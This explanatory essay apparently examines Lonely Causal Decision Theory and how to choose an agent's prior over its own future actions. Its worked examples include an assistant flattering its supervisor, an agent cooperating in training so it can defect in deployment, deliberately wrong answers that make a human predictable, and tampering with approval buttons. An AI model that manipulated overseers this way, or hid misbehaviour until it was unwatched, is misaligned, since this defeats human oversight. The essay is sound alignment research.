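# Choosing a prior over an agent's own future actions to resist manipulation while keeping good decisions

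## What the problem is and where it was posed

An agent that plans chooses its actions by predicting their effects, which often include other people's decisions. AI safety researchers worry that a program with an accurate model of the people around it may find that the best way to reach its goal is to change their minds. One proposed remedy is to make the program plan as if its present action could not affect anyone's later decisions, including its own. The program then needs a fixed assumption about how those decisions will turn out, which in turn requires an assumption about its own future behaviour. How to choose this second assumption is an open question.

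Suppose an assistant program writes reports for a supervisor and gains 10 points each time the supervisor approves one. If it works carefully, the supervisor approves 60% of its reports. If it works hastily and uses the time saved to flatter the supervisor, the supervisor approves 90%. The assistant also gains 2 points whenever a report passes an automatic check for errors, which 90% of careful reports and 40% of hasty ones do. Careful work therefore earns an average of 6 + 1.8 = 7.8 points per report, while hasty work with flattery earns 9 + 0.8 = 9.8. The assistant chooses flattery because it earns more points, and better predictions would not change this choice because its predictions are already correct.

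### The case as a causal model

A causal model is a graph of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a rule that determines each variable's value from its causes. In the assistant's case, arrows run from its action to the supervisor's verdict and the error check's result, and from both of these to the points. The verdict is a decision node, a variable whose value an agent chooses. That agent may be a person, another machine, or the same program at a later time. The descendants of the present action are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

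Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use graphs of this sort to work out what a machine learning system has reason to influence. Their example resembles the flattering assistant. A recommender system picks posts for a user and scores points for clicks, but the posts also shift the user's opinions. A more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system can gain by stirring up emotions. This is called an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the agent could increase its utility, or score, by influencing a variable that affects it. For problems with a single decision, they prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The theorem shows when the incentive is possible for some choice of numbers, but doesn't measure how strong it is.

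In the assistant's case, the causal path runs from its action to the supervisor's verdict to its points. Flattery gains it 3 points through the verdict and loses it 1 through the error check. An incentive to manipulate is a reason to act that exists only because the act changes what some agent will later decide, and those 3 points are such a reason. But this definition also covers an honest assistant that wins approval by doing better work, since it too gains points through the supervisor's verdict and its causal diagram has the same arrows.

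The assistant so far follows causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail it is wasted too, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would raise his chance of passing. The remedy is to weight each outcome by its probability given the act:

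EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × U(a and s)

where a is the act, U is utility, and the sum runs over the possible states s of the world. CDT reads the "if" causally. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, but the first toss does nothing to the second, and CDT gives such links no weight.

### Planning as if later decisions were fixed

Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT) deliberately reintroduces the student's mistake, but only where consequences pass through somebody's decision. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) describes an agent that takes a causal model of its situation, cuts the influence of its present action on every other decision node, replaces each of those decisions with a fixed distribution, and then chooses as CDT would. The agent makes these cuts only at the moment of decision. The rest of the time, it can keep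 and improve an accurate model of how people respond to it.

Holtman (2021) had described a wider family of designs earlier the same year in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. In his terms, the deliberately altered model is a "planning world". The agent works out the best action in the planning world and then performs that action in the real world.

Suppose that in the assistant's planning world, the supervisor approves 70% of reports whatever the assistant does. Careful work now earns 7 + 1.8 = 8.8 points and flattery earns 7 + 0.8 = 7.8, so the assistant works carefully. A different approval rate would change both totals by the same amount, so the assistant would still choose careful work.

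Without the error check, however, both options earn exactly 7, so the assistant has no basis for choosing between them. Shimi and Hubinger get the same result in one of their test problems, where a human's approval is the agent's only source of utility, and they concede that an LCDT agent could not even ask a person to open a door for it. They mainly hope to use such agents to simulate other systems, which does not require influencing anyone.

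### A substitute for a definition of deception

Shimi and Hubinger would ideally forbid only deception, but they see no good definition of it. A definition precise enough to catch every trick would have to specify what people really want, which they think is nearly the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Even a good definition might be impossible to enforce against a system smarter than its overseers. In their example, a painting program plagiarises, and finding a picture to copy is probably easier than detecting that it was copied. They therefore deliberately look for an "overapproximation", a broader property that rules out deception along with some harmless behaviour.

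The property they chose is a kind of myopia. The obvious kind limits how many steps ahead an agent may plan, but nobody knows where to set the limit, since the agent is useless if it is too short and has room to deceive if it is too long. A time limit also doesn't always remove the agent's interest in the future. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post by Mark Xu, discusses agents that would never give up utility now for utility later. Such an agent may still take the future into account if it reasons that other agents like itself will choose as it does.

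An LCDT agent ignores any influence it would have through anyone's decisions, but it may weigh other consequences even if they are decades away. One commenter under the post found "myopia" a misleading word for this, with some justification.

One test problem illustrates the aim with an agent that cannot tell whether it is at a training step, where an overseer sees its action, or at a deployment step, where nobody does. In training, defecting earns 1 and ends the run, while cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent on to the next step. In deployment, defecting earns 4, and cooperating at the last step earns nothing. With one step of each kind, an agent that always defects gets 1. An agent that defects with probability 5/8 at each step averages about 1.56, so a capable planner has a reason to cooperate some of the time to reach the larger reward. The LCDT agent disregards any effect of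 its action on the overseer, sees that defecting in deployment earns a reward, and defects every time.

Shimi and Hubinger count that as a success. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger explains that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that is never deceptive, and that such an agent need not be aligned. If it would misbehave in deployment, it will also misbehave in training, where its developers can see the behaviour and correct it. This aim is much narrower than safety, and the developers must still work out how to correct what they find.

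### The question about the prior

Once the link from the assistant's action to the supervisor's verdict is cut, the planning world needs another way to determine the verdict. Shimi and Hubinger assume that the agent has "some fixed prior over its own decision" (a prior is a probability distribution that one starts from) and average the supervisor's responses over it. They say it is not clear how to compute such a prior. This does no harm in their own test problems, because the prior never affects what the agent does there. They say the prior can make a difference only if the agent's action affects some later variable through a path with no agent on it, and some later agent also affects that variable.

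A small change to the assistant's situation meets both conditions. Suppose the error check runs only on reports that the supervisor has approved, and careful work loses the assistant 0.75 points for the computing time it uses. Care still adds 1 point to the expected value of the check, but only when the check takes place. If the supervisor approves with probability p, care gains the assistant p points on average and loses it 0.75. The assistant will therefore work carefully if the probability of approval in its planning world is above 75% and hastily if it is below, so the assumption now determines the action.

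Holtman raised the problem in a long comment under the post, where he set out to restate LCDT in exact mathematical terms. He found that the definition did not specify where the original causal model comes from, how to tell which of its variables are agents' decisions, or how to construct the prior. In particular, he asked whether the prior may take into account some or all of the events that came before the decision. He thought the designer could treat this gap as a setting to tune, so it was not necessarily a fault. Different values would strike different balances between suppressing manipulation and keeping the agent's decisions effective.

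One might want such a setting when, for example, the assistant and the supervisor have worked together for months. A prior that draws on their history should forecast the supervisor's verdicts better, and better forecasts make for better plans. But that history includes whatever the assistant did to the supervisor, and leaving the history out presumably weakens the forecast.

Shimi, replying to another commenter, wrote that he did not know how to decide where the prior should come from. Researchers have since continued to explore other ways of making agents deliberately short-sighted. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which optimises each action against a human's sense of whether it is generally a good one. The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to score well in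 a way its designers did not intend. It relies on human approval, which an LCDT agent cannot work towards.

### Which distribution, and whose manipulation

Two different distributions are in play, and discussions of LCDT slide easily from one to the other. The own-action prior is a distribution over what the assistant itself does: with probability q it flatters, with probability 1 − q it works carefully. The substituted distribution is what the planning world then holds about the supervisor, and it follows from the prior by averaging:

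p = 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)

When q is one third, p is 70%, the figure in the earlier calculation, and when q is two thirds, p is 80%. In the version where the check runs only on approved reports, the assistant with the lower q works hastily and the one with the higher q works carefully. Oddly, this means the assistant does better work when it starts out believing that it is probably a flatterer.

A designer could also write 70% straight into the planning world without mentioning the assistant's own behaviour. The distinction matters because a proposal about the later decisions need not contain an own-action prior. Shimi's informal account in the comments blurs this a little. He describes the agent as reasoning that the human already has a model of what it will do, and that nothing can change that model. This treats the prior as the human's, whereas in his technical description the agent averages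 the human's responses over the agent's own distribution.

"Resisting manipulation" is also ambiguous. It mainly means that the agent does not manipulate others, but it could also mean that others cannot exploit the agent. A design may do well on one and badly on the other. Holtman discusses an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and he lists as a safety feature that human opponents could exploit this weakness if it ever came to an all-out fight.

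The other side of Holtman's trade-off is what his comment calls "economic decision making effectiveness", by which he means getting useful work done, not markets or prices. Usefulness has to be part of the question because suppressing manipulation is trivial without it. Holtman points out that deleting every utility variable from the planning world reliably makes an agent indifferent, but also breaks any connection between the agent's goal and its actions. Checking that the resulting behaviour is "rational" in the economist's sense is not enough either. He shows that any behaviour passes that test under a reward function that gives 1 point for exactly that behaviour and nothing for anything else. The fair measure of the assistant is how good its reports are in the real world, regardless of how they score in its planning world.

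## How an agent's influence on later decisions is cut

An LCDT agent starts from an accurate causal model and reaches a decision in five steps:

1. It copies the model.
2. It finds the other decision nodes in the copy.
3. It follows each path of arrows from its present action to another decision node and cuts the last arrow on the path.
4. It gives each node that has lost an arrow a fixed distribution. This is the average of how the node would respond to each of the agent's options, weighted by the own-action prior.
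5. It computes the expected utility of each option in the altered copy and takes the best one, as CDT would.

The fourth step uses this formula:

P′(D) = Σ p(a) × P(D given a)

Here D is the later decision, the sum runs over the agent's options a, and p(a) is the probability that the own-action prior gives to each option. P(D given a) comes from the accurate model, and P′(D) is the substituted distribution. Because the sum covers all the options, P′(D) is the same whichever option the agent is considering. If D has other causes, the agent keeps D's dependence on them. For example, if a supervisor approves fewer reports when their workload is heavy, the agent averages separately for heavy and light workloads.

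Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) had already used almost the same construction in *Quantifying causal influences* to measure the strength of a causal arrow, which they define by how much the overall distribution changes when the arrow is removed. They compare the arrow to a wire between two devices. When the wire is cut, the loose end still needs an input, so they feed it independent random draws from the cause's own distribution.

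One of their examples is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the keenest to have it. Cutting the arrow from wanting the vaccine to becoming infected corresponds to an experiment that hands out the same number of doses at random, so that wanting the vaccine no longer affects who gets it. Similarly, the supervisor in an LCDT agent's planning world responds to a message drawn at random from the own-action prior, rather than to the one the assistant is considering. Janzing and colleagues always use the cause's actual distribution, because it is the only one that can be observed at the cut arrow, whereas LCDT leaves the choice of p(a) open.

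The agent cuts the last arrow on a path because the earlier ones may carry effects that it is still allowed to consider. When the assistant writes a report, its action shapes the text, which both the supervisor and the automatic error check use. If the assistant cuts the arrow from the text to the supervisor's verdict, the error check still responds to how carefully the assistant works. Cutting the arrow from the action to the text would remove that effect too. Holtman points out that counterfactual oracles do cut the first arrow. These are question-answering programs that choose their answers for the case in which nobody reads them.

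A path may also run through one person's decision to another's, as when the supervisor's verdict influences her manager. Read literally, the third step would also cut the arrow from the supervisor to the manager, since it is the last arrow on a path from the assistant to the manager. Shimi and Hubinger probably don't intend this, because they contrast LCDT with a variant that also cuts the links among other agents. Keeping the arrow is harmless here because the assistant cannot influence the manager through the supervisor once her verdict no longer responds to the assistant.

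### Two worked examples

The following two cases are hypothetical. In the first, the assistant sends its supervisor a single message and earns 1 point if she approves. A plain message wins approval with probability 0.5. A flattering message wins it with probability 0.9, but writing it subtracts 0.1 points. A CDT agent flatters because its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with flattery and 0.5 without.

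Let p be the probability that the LCDT agent's prior over its own actions assigns to flattery. The substituted probability of approval is 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p, whichever message the agent is considering. The plain message is worth 0.5 + 0.4p and the flattering one 0.4 + 0.4p. Since the only effect of choosing flattery in this calculation is to lower the value by 0.1 points, the agent sends the plain message whatever p is.

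In the other case, an agent can give up 1 point now to plant a field, which yields 3 points if its later self harvests it. Suppose the later self always harvests a planted field. A CDT agent then plants, for a net gain of 2 points. An LCDT agent has to treat the later self's choice as independent of its own. If q is the probability of harvesting in its planning world, planting is worth 3q − 1 and not planting is worth 0, so the agent plants only if q is above one third.

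By the formula, q here equals the prior probability of planting, because the later self harvests exactly when the earlier self has planted. The agent therefore plants only if that probability is above one in three. Shimi and Hubinger describe a similar case in which an agent starts building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to carry on. They note that this requires the agent to believe strongly that it will take the action.

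The difference between the two cases shows up in what each option earns once the later decision is known:

| Option | Points if the supervisor approves, or the later self harvests | Points if not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 1 | 0 |
| Flattering message | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Plant | 2 | −1 |
| Do not plant | 0 | 0 |

The plain message is better than the flattering one by 0.1 in both columns, so the agent should choose it whatever it assumes about the supervisor. Planting is better by 2 in one column and worse by 1 in the other, so the agent has to know how likely each column is. Comparing options column by column is valid in the planning world because the agent's action there does not affect the later decision, although the same comparison misled the student with the exam.

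The harvest meets both of Shimi and Hubinger's conditions for the prior to matter, because planting and the later self's decision to harvest each affect the crop directly.

In the message example, whether the conditions hold depends on how the model represents utility. If the points lost for flattery and the points gained for approval are separate utility variables, neither variable is directly influenced by both the assistant and the supervisor, and the conditions correctly imply that p is irrelevant. If the model has a single variable for total points, both conditions hold, but p still makes no difference because the two amounts are simply added. The conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient for the prior to matter. The value of the agent's action must also depend on the other decision, strongly enough to reverse the order of the options. Even then, many changes to the prior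 have no effect. For example, the agent plants whether q is 0.5 or 0.9.

When there is more than one later decision, the formula does not specify whether they respond to the same random draw from the prior or to separate draws. Suppose that two supervisors read the message and both must approve it, and that p is 0.5, so each approves with probability 0.7. If they respond to separate draws, both approve 49% of the time. If they respond to the same draw, both approve 53% of the time, because they are more likely to agree. Both versions remove the assistant's reason to flatter, since it cannot affect either probability, but they give different forecasts.

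Shimi and Hubinger define the averaging for one node at a time, which suggests separate draws. Janzing and colleagues also use a separate draw for every arrow they cut. They show that if the draws are not independent, variables can remain correlated even after all the arrows between them are cut.

Holtman also objects that drawing these averages for ten later decisions would add ten sub-diagrams to the model. He suggests it may sometimes be easier to keep the arrows into a later decision and cut the arrows out of it, putting a new variable with a fixed distribution in the decision's place. The modelled supervisor would still respond favourably to flattery, but the assistant's points would come from the new variable instead of from her. This version doesn't need an own-action prior.

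### A benchmark and two rejected variants

Shimi and Hubinger test LCDT on a set of small decision problems. In one, Iterated Imitation, an agent gains by deliberately giving wrong answers. The agent and a human each choose between two actions in each of n rounds. In the first n − 1 rounds, the agent knows what the human will do and earns 1 point for doing the same. In the last round, a match earns 2n points. The human chooses at random in that round unless the agent gave the wrong answer in every earlier round, in which case the human copies the agent.

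An agent that always matches the human earns n − 1 points in the early rounds and has an even chance of earning the final 2n, for an average of 2n − 1. An agent that deliberately fails every early round earns nothing in those rounds but is certain to earn the final 2n. With ten rounds, the expected totals are 19 and 20, so a CDT agent gets nine easy questions wrong to make the human predictable in the tenth.

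The LCDT agent cuts the links from each of its choices to the human's later choices and to its own. In the model it plans with, an early mistake loses a point and gains nothing, so it matches the human in every round until the last. By then the human is choosing at random, and either action does equally well. The prior doesn't affect this result, because an early choice can affect the final reward only through somebody's later decision. Shimi and Hubinger derived the result from the diagram and did not train a system. With their payoffs, short-sightedness loses one point however many rounds there are, so the problem is a better test of whether the cut works than of how much reward it gives up.

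They also tried a milder version, LCDT[N], which lets the agent take account of influence that passes through up to N decisions and cuts only influence that passes through more. LCDT[0] is ordinary LCDT, and as N grows the theory approaches CDT. A designer might hope that an intermediate N would recover some useful influence over people, such as the ability to ask for help.

Shimi and Hubinger reject the idea because it already fails at N = 1. In Iterated Imitation, the early rounds link directly to the last one, so a single permitted step is enough to make deliberate failure worthwhile. In the problem with training and deployment steps, LCDT[1] sometimes cooperates to affect what the overseer will do. It also changes its own algorithm in nearly every problem where it can. In the flattering message example, LCDT[1] flatters just as CDT does, because only the supervisor's decision lies between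 the flattery and the points.

Symmetric CDT goes further than LCDT by replacing every decision node except the current one with a fixed distribution, which also cuts the links among other agents. Shimi and Hubinger describe it as a version of LCDT that expects everyone else to use LCDT. They reject it because it can't model other agents interacting, which their main application requires. They want an LCDT agent to simulate HCH, an imagined setup in which a person answers a question by consulting simulated people, who can consult others in turn. Under Symmetric CDT, the simulated people's answers would not depend on the questions they were asked. Similarly, if the supervisor in an office asks a colleague for a second opinion, the assistant would have to plan as if the supervisor were going to ignore the reply.

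### Which variables count as decisions

All of this depends on the second step, where the agent finds the decision nodes. In their test problems, Shimi and Hubinger assume that someone has already labelled these nodes. They say that none of the guarantees hold if the labels are wrong, and give the example of an agent that models a person as a mechanism with many parts, none of which is itself an agent. The LCDT agent would then find no decision nodes and cut nothing. In the message example, it would again compare 0.8 with 0.5 and choose to flatter.

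One commenter imagined an LCDT agent reasoning that it can never influence an agent, but that it has found some inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that make useful things happen. The authors' side replied that the agent may learn this relationship but must disregard it when it decides. It would need to recognise that the parts make up a person and keep treating the whole person as beyond its influence. This is the right behaviour, but the reply doesn't provide a way to produce it.

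Shimi and Hubinger make two tentative suggestions. A capable world model may already represent agents, as a language model presumably must to reproduce texts full of people with intentions. Alternatively, developers could train the agent to imitate how humans attribute beliefs and goals. People tend to see agents where there are none, so it would mostly err on the side of caution. But Holtman notes that one variable in a learned model may represent a large part of the world, including vases, conveyor belts and people. Someone would have to split that variable before the agent could cut only the links to the people. He still thinks imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation.

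A year after the LCDT post, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took a more exact approach in *Discovering Agents*. They set out to identify agents by experiment, partly because mislabelling them can spoil a safety analysis. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

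Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Heading right finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and heading left 30%. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse can learn this, the mouse will start heading left.

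To turn this into a test, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a second variable that represents the rule by which the first responds to its causes. The experimenter changes the rule for something downstream, such as the cheese, and checks whether the mouse's own rule changes. The experimenter then repeats the change with every effect of the mouse's choice removed. If the mouse's rule now stays the same, the mouse was responding because of what its choice would bring about, and the choice counts as a decision. A further check separates goals from means. The mouse cares how slippery the ice is only as long as its position determines whether it gets the cheese, so its position is not a goal in itself.

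They prove that a procedure built on such experiments correctly recovers every decision and goal under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable. Nobody could meet these fully with a human supervisor. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also mark variables that are not decisions. This is probably the better error for an LCDT agent, because a wrongly marked variable makes the agent ignore an effect it could have used, while a missed decision restores the incentive to manipulate.

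The test also doesn't quite match what LCDT needs, because it checks whether a system adapts to the consequences of its choices, not whether it can be manipulated. Kenton and colleagues expect their method to classify people reliably as agents, since people usually adapt when they learn that the consequences have changed. But they also remark that humans can be nearly perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. A supervisor who approves messages out of habit, whatever the consequences, might well fail the test in that setting while remaining open to flattery. An LCDT agent that relied on the test would then not cut the arrow from its own decision to hers.

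Machines raise a similar problem. A trained program whose behaviour no longer changes is generally not an agent by this definition, because it will not adapt to new consequences, but the program together with its training process is. An LCDT agent's treatment of another machine would therefore depend on whether its model included the training process as part of that machine.

### What the cut leaves in place

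The agent can change the circumstances in which people decide even when every decision node is correctly marked. Joe Collman, commenting under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, gives the example of a person flying a kite. The agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily, and the agent initially gives each a probability of one third. If the agent considers burning the kite, the person in its planning world still has a two-thirds chance of steering a kite that no longer exists.

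Collman argued that the agent must then either assume that its action fails or plan with an incoherent model. Nearly everything an agent does alters somebody's options a little, so an agent that assumed failure would believe it can do almost nothing. Hubinger accepted the incoherence, arguing that it arises only when the agent makes a decision and does not affect what it learns. Holtman pictured a planning world in which the person mimes steering an invisible kite. He noted that a causal model will always produce a score for such a scene, but the score may be strange and may lead the agent to choose a strange action.

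Collman also noticed that the result can depend on how someone draws the model. One diagram might make the kite's existence depend on whether the agent burned it, and another on whether the person can fly it. The two are equivalent in the real world, but after the cut, the agent expects the kite to be gone in one planning world and intact in the other.

In his other example, someone is about to press button A or button B, and the agent swaps the wires so that each button does what the other used to do. This changes the effect of pressing each button without influencing which one the person presses. Because the wiring is not anybody's decision, LCDT does not cut the agent's influence through it. Collman concluded that the agent would have to ignore its influence on the effects of other people's decisions as well as on the decisions themselves.

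In the message example, the cut removes the assistant's incentive to win the supervisor over but leaves its incentive to make her opinion irrelevant. Suppose the assistant can wire both of her buttons to "approve", also with a penalty of 0.1 points. In its planning world, this is worth 0.9, while the plain message is worth 0.5 + 0.4p. The assistant will therefore tamper with the buttons unless it was already certain that it would flatter (p = 1), in which case the two options tie.

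One of the post's authors replied that he had not thought of this case. He first called it open misbehaviour rather than deception, because an agent that expects no reaction from its overseers would reveal what it had done. Collman thought it more accurate to say that the agent would not try to hide its actions, since it has no reason to reveal them either, and the author agreed.

That may be enough for developers to notice the rewiring during training, but Collman objected that if they correct every trick they notice, the agent may end up with only the tricks they miss. The author replied that any such method faces this problem and that he did not know how to solve it.

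## Which distribution to use for the later decisions

An LCDT agent has to assume something about the later decisions it has cut itself off from, and in the case of the field, this assumption determines what it does. Planting is worth 3q − 1 in the planning world, where q is the probability that the later self harvests, so the agent plants only if q is above one third. In the real world planting gains 2 points, and an agent that leaves the field bare has decided badly. Six possible assumptions give these results:

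| Assumption about the later self | q | Value of planting in the planning world | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It picks one of ten actions at random | 0.1 | −0.7 | Does not plant |
| It does nothing from now on | 0 | −1 | Does not plant |
| It decides by the same method as now | 1 | 2 | Plants |
| It acts as often as it did in the past | Drifts to 0 or 1 | Drifts to −1 or 2 | Depends on its early record |
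| It does whatever makes the forecast correct | 0, 1/3 or 1 | −1, 0 or 2 | Matches the forecast |
| It does whatever is worst for the agent | 0 | −1 | Does not plant |

### Acting at random

The simplest distribution gives every available action the same probability. If harvesting is one of ten actions the later self could take, q is 0.1 and planting is worth −0.7. The designer gets the same figure by spreading the own-action prior evenly over ten present options, one of which is planting.

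A uniform distribution over later actions needs no data, but it depends on how the designer counts those actions. If the later self can only harvest or not harvest, q is 0.5 and the agent plants. With three options planting is worth 0, and with four or more it is a loss. A designer could therefore stop the agent from planting by splitting "leave the crop" into options such as "leave it and rest" and "leave it and mend the fence". Long plans do especially badly. If the crop needs three later steps and each is one of ten options, q falls to one in a thousand.

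An agent that expects to act at random will also guard against its own later actions. Suppose it will later choose among ten actions, one of which is to burn down a barn worth 20 points. It would never choose that action, but it expects a one-in-ten chance of doing so, which is an expected loss of 2 points. It will therefore give up to 2 points for a lock. LCDT permits this because the lock changes what the later action achieves without changing the later decision.

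Holtman nevertheless recommends a random prior when an agent could gain by surprising someone. His example, in the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, is a football-playing agent that shoots from close range, so the human goalkeeper has to pick a side before he can see where the ball is going. The agent is better at kicking left, so a realistic own-action prior has it kicking left most of the time. The keeper in the planning world expects this and tends to go left, so the agent may do best by kicking right, which Holtman considers a form of deception.

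The prior can change which way the agent kicks, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a keeper saves 40% of left kicks and 80% of right kicks when he picks the correct side, and none when he picks the wrong one. He goes left as often as he expects a left kick. If the prior on kicking left is 90%, the agent expects to score 64% of the time with a left kick and 92% with a right kick, so it kicks right. If the prior is 50%, it expects to score 80% of the time with a left kick and 60% with a right kick. It then kicks left, its stronger side, and can't gain by surprising the keeper.

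But as Holtman says, a keeper who knows this design can always go left. The agent then scores only 60% of the time. If it instead chose at random, kicking left with probability two-thirds, it would score 73% of the time whatever the keeper did.

A commenter pointed out a mistake in the example, and Holtman added a correction. If the keeper and the agent choose simultaneously, no arrow runs from the kick to the keeper's choice, so LCDT has nothing to cut and the prior has no effect. The example works only if the game is repeated and the keeper remembers the agent's earlier kicks. The commenter doubted that this would be deception even then, because the agent openly reveals what it wants by kicking.

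Collman raised a different objection. He expected the agent to play the Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and so to kick left most of the time with or without LCDT. He thought it would switch to the right only if it was certain the keeper would go left. Holtman answered that he had been thinking of an agent that computes a single best action. Such an agent would mix its kicks only if the keeper would notice and exploit a lopsided strategy, and LCDT removes that reaction from the planning world.

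With the numbers above, Holtman is right about an agent that picks one action, since it switches to kicking right as soon as the keeper's probability of going left exceeds two-thirds. At the equilibrium, where that probability is exactly two-thirds, surprise gains the agent nothing, as Collman says. But both kicks are then equally good in the planning world, so the agent has no reason to keep to the equilibrium mix. Holtman says only that it "may end up" playing the equilibrium if the prior already assumes that everyone does.

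### Doing nothing, or carrying on as now

Shimi and Hubinger use their paperclip factory example to explain how an LCDT agent could still carry out a long plan. A half-built factory makes the later self's work easier, so the agent has a reason to start building if it expects that self to continue. They call this cooperation "acausal" because the agent does not believe it is influencing the later decision. They suggest that anyone who wants to rule out such plans should first work out which priors allow them.

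Steven Byrnes, a commenter, described two priors that show the difference. In the first, the agent assumes that it will do nothing after its current decision, and its designers prevent it from revising this assumption. The agent therefore has no reason to start a plan that it would have to continue. In the field example, q is 0 and planting loses a point.

In Byrnes's other version, the agent assumes that it will make its later decisions by much the same method as the present one. It takes the first step of a plan because it is confident that it will take the next. In the field example, the agent expects its later self to want the crop as much as it does now and to set out to harvest it, whether or not the agent plants now. Planting is worthwhile because it ensures that the later self will find a crop, and the agent need not believe that planting changes the later self's mind. Shimi agreed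 with Byrnes's account and added that the path from the agent's action to the factory must not pass through another agent.

Byrnes expects capable reasoning to need many steps, in which a system looks at a problem from different sides and gathers background knowledge. He argued that an agent that expects to stop a tenth of a second from now has no reason to start this process, but that if its designers give it the more human-like prior, it goes back to making long-term plans. Shimi accepted that this was a problem for an LCDT agent that has to solve problems directly, but replied that the agent could still think things through while simulating another system.

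Under the do-nothing prior, the agent can also pursue distant goals through anything that runs by itself. Suppose it can buy an automatic harvester for 1 extra point. Planting and buying the machine together cost 2 points and yield 3, so the agent does both, although it would earn more by harvesting the crop itself. A designer who chose this prior to keep the agent's plans short might instead get an agent that prefers machines that need no supervision.

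The assumption that the later self will decide by the same method is weak in a different way, because it does not always determine a probability. The table's value of 1 comes from supposing that the later self tries to harvest whether or not there is a crop. If it harvests only when there is a crop, the agent cannot forecast the harvest without first knowing whether it will plant, which is what it is trying to decide.

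### Learning from past behaviour

The agent could instead forecast its own behaviour from its record. Let p be the probability it assigns to its own planting. If the later self harvests exactly when it finds a crop, p equals q.

Suppose the designer starts the agent with an invented record of ten seasons. If it planted in four of them, p is 0.4 and planting is worth 0.2, so the agent plants. The record then has five plantings in eleven seasons, which makes planting look better still. After ten real seasons p has reached 0.70, and after ninety it has reached 0.94. If the invented record has only three plantings, planting is worth −0.1, so the agent leaves the field bare, and p falls to 0.15 after ten real seasons and 0.03 after ninety.

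By then the first agent has earned 180 points and the second none, although they have the same world and goal and their starting records differ by only one invented season. Each agent's forecasts of its own behaviour become more and more accurate, so comparing those forecasts with what it does would not expose the problem. The second agent has an accurate causal model, in which it would harvest the field if it planted it, but LCDT makes the agent disregard this when it decides.

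Learning can settle the prior between the extremes. One example is the assistant whose reports go through an error check only if the supervisor approves them. It works carefully when its record is mostly flattery and flatters when its record is mostly careful work, so its record settles near half and half.

In the repeated football game, the agent's record similarly settles at the equilibrium proportion of two-thirds left kicks. But the agent follows a fixed rule rather than choosing at random, so a keeper who worked out the rule could predict every kick and hold the agent to 47%. A prior learned from experience can therefore let others exploit the agent, even if it removes the agent's own incentive to influence them.

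Theorists have studied a learned self-forecast most closely in Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues described in 2023. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that plans optimally over a very broad class of possible environments and that no real computer could run. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions instead of searching through all possible plans. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies, or rules of behaviour, and adjusts the weights after each action according to how well each policy predicted it. The agent then chooses the action that would bring the most reward if its later actions followed the mixture.

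The agent's record includes many times when it picked the best action it could find. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the mixture can learn this pattern and predict that the agent will keep improving its choices. So an agent that starts with past frequencies could eventually arrive at something like Byrnes's second prior.

Self-AIXI's forecast of its later actions depends on the action it is considering now, which LCDT does not allow. For example, one of its policies might be to harvest whenever there is a crop. Once that policy has enough weight, the agent can predict that planting will lead to a harvest. But if the agent never plants, it doesn't learn what it would do with a crop.

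Random exploration is the usual remedy. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) study an agent that predicts its own future rewards and takes a random action at a small fixed rate. They prove that its results eventually come within any chosen margin of the best possible if the predictors it considers include the correct one. They also apply their methods to Self-AIXI, whose original convergence proof relied on assumptions they consider ad hoc.

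Exploration helps an LCDT agent much less, because the agent averages over how often it plants and disregards what follows when it does. If an agent that otherwise never plants chooses at random in 10% of seasons, it plants in 5% of them, far below the one third at which planting starts to look worthwhile. To pass that threshold through exploration alone, it would have to choose at random in more than two-thirds of seasons. The designers could also force it to plant until plantings made up more than a third of its record. For the agent with three plantings in a hundred seasons, that would take another 46 seasons in a row.

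Another question is whether the agent should treat the option it is considering as evidence of what kind of agent it is. Suppose it assigns probability 0.2 to being a farmer, who plants and harvests, and 0.8 to being an idler, who doesn't plant and wouldn't harvest even if there were a crop. If these probabilities stay fixed while it compares its options, planting is worth 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. If it updates them on each option, planting proves that it is a farmer, so q becomes 1 and planting is worth 2.

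Wyeth and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that one equation in the original account of Self-AIXI leaves out this update, which they think was probably unintentional. Read literally, the equation describes an agent that follows causal decision theory one step at a time. The intended agent is evidential: it treats its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world. An LCDT agent that learned a self-model would have to keep the weights fixed. Otherwise its forecast of the later decision would change with the option it was considering, which is the kind of dependence LCDT is meant to remove.

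### Forecasts that make themselves true

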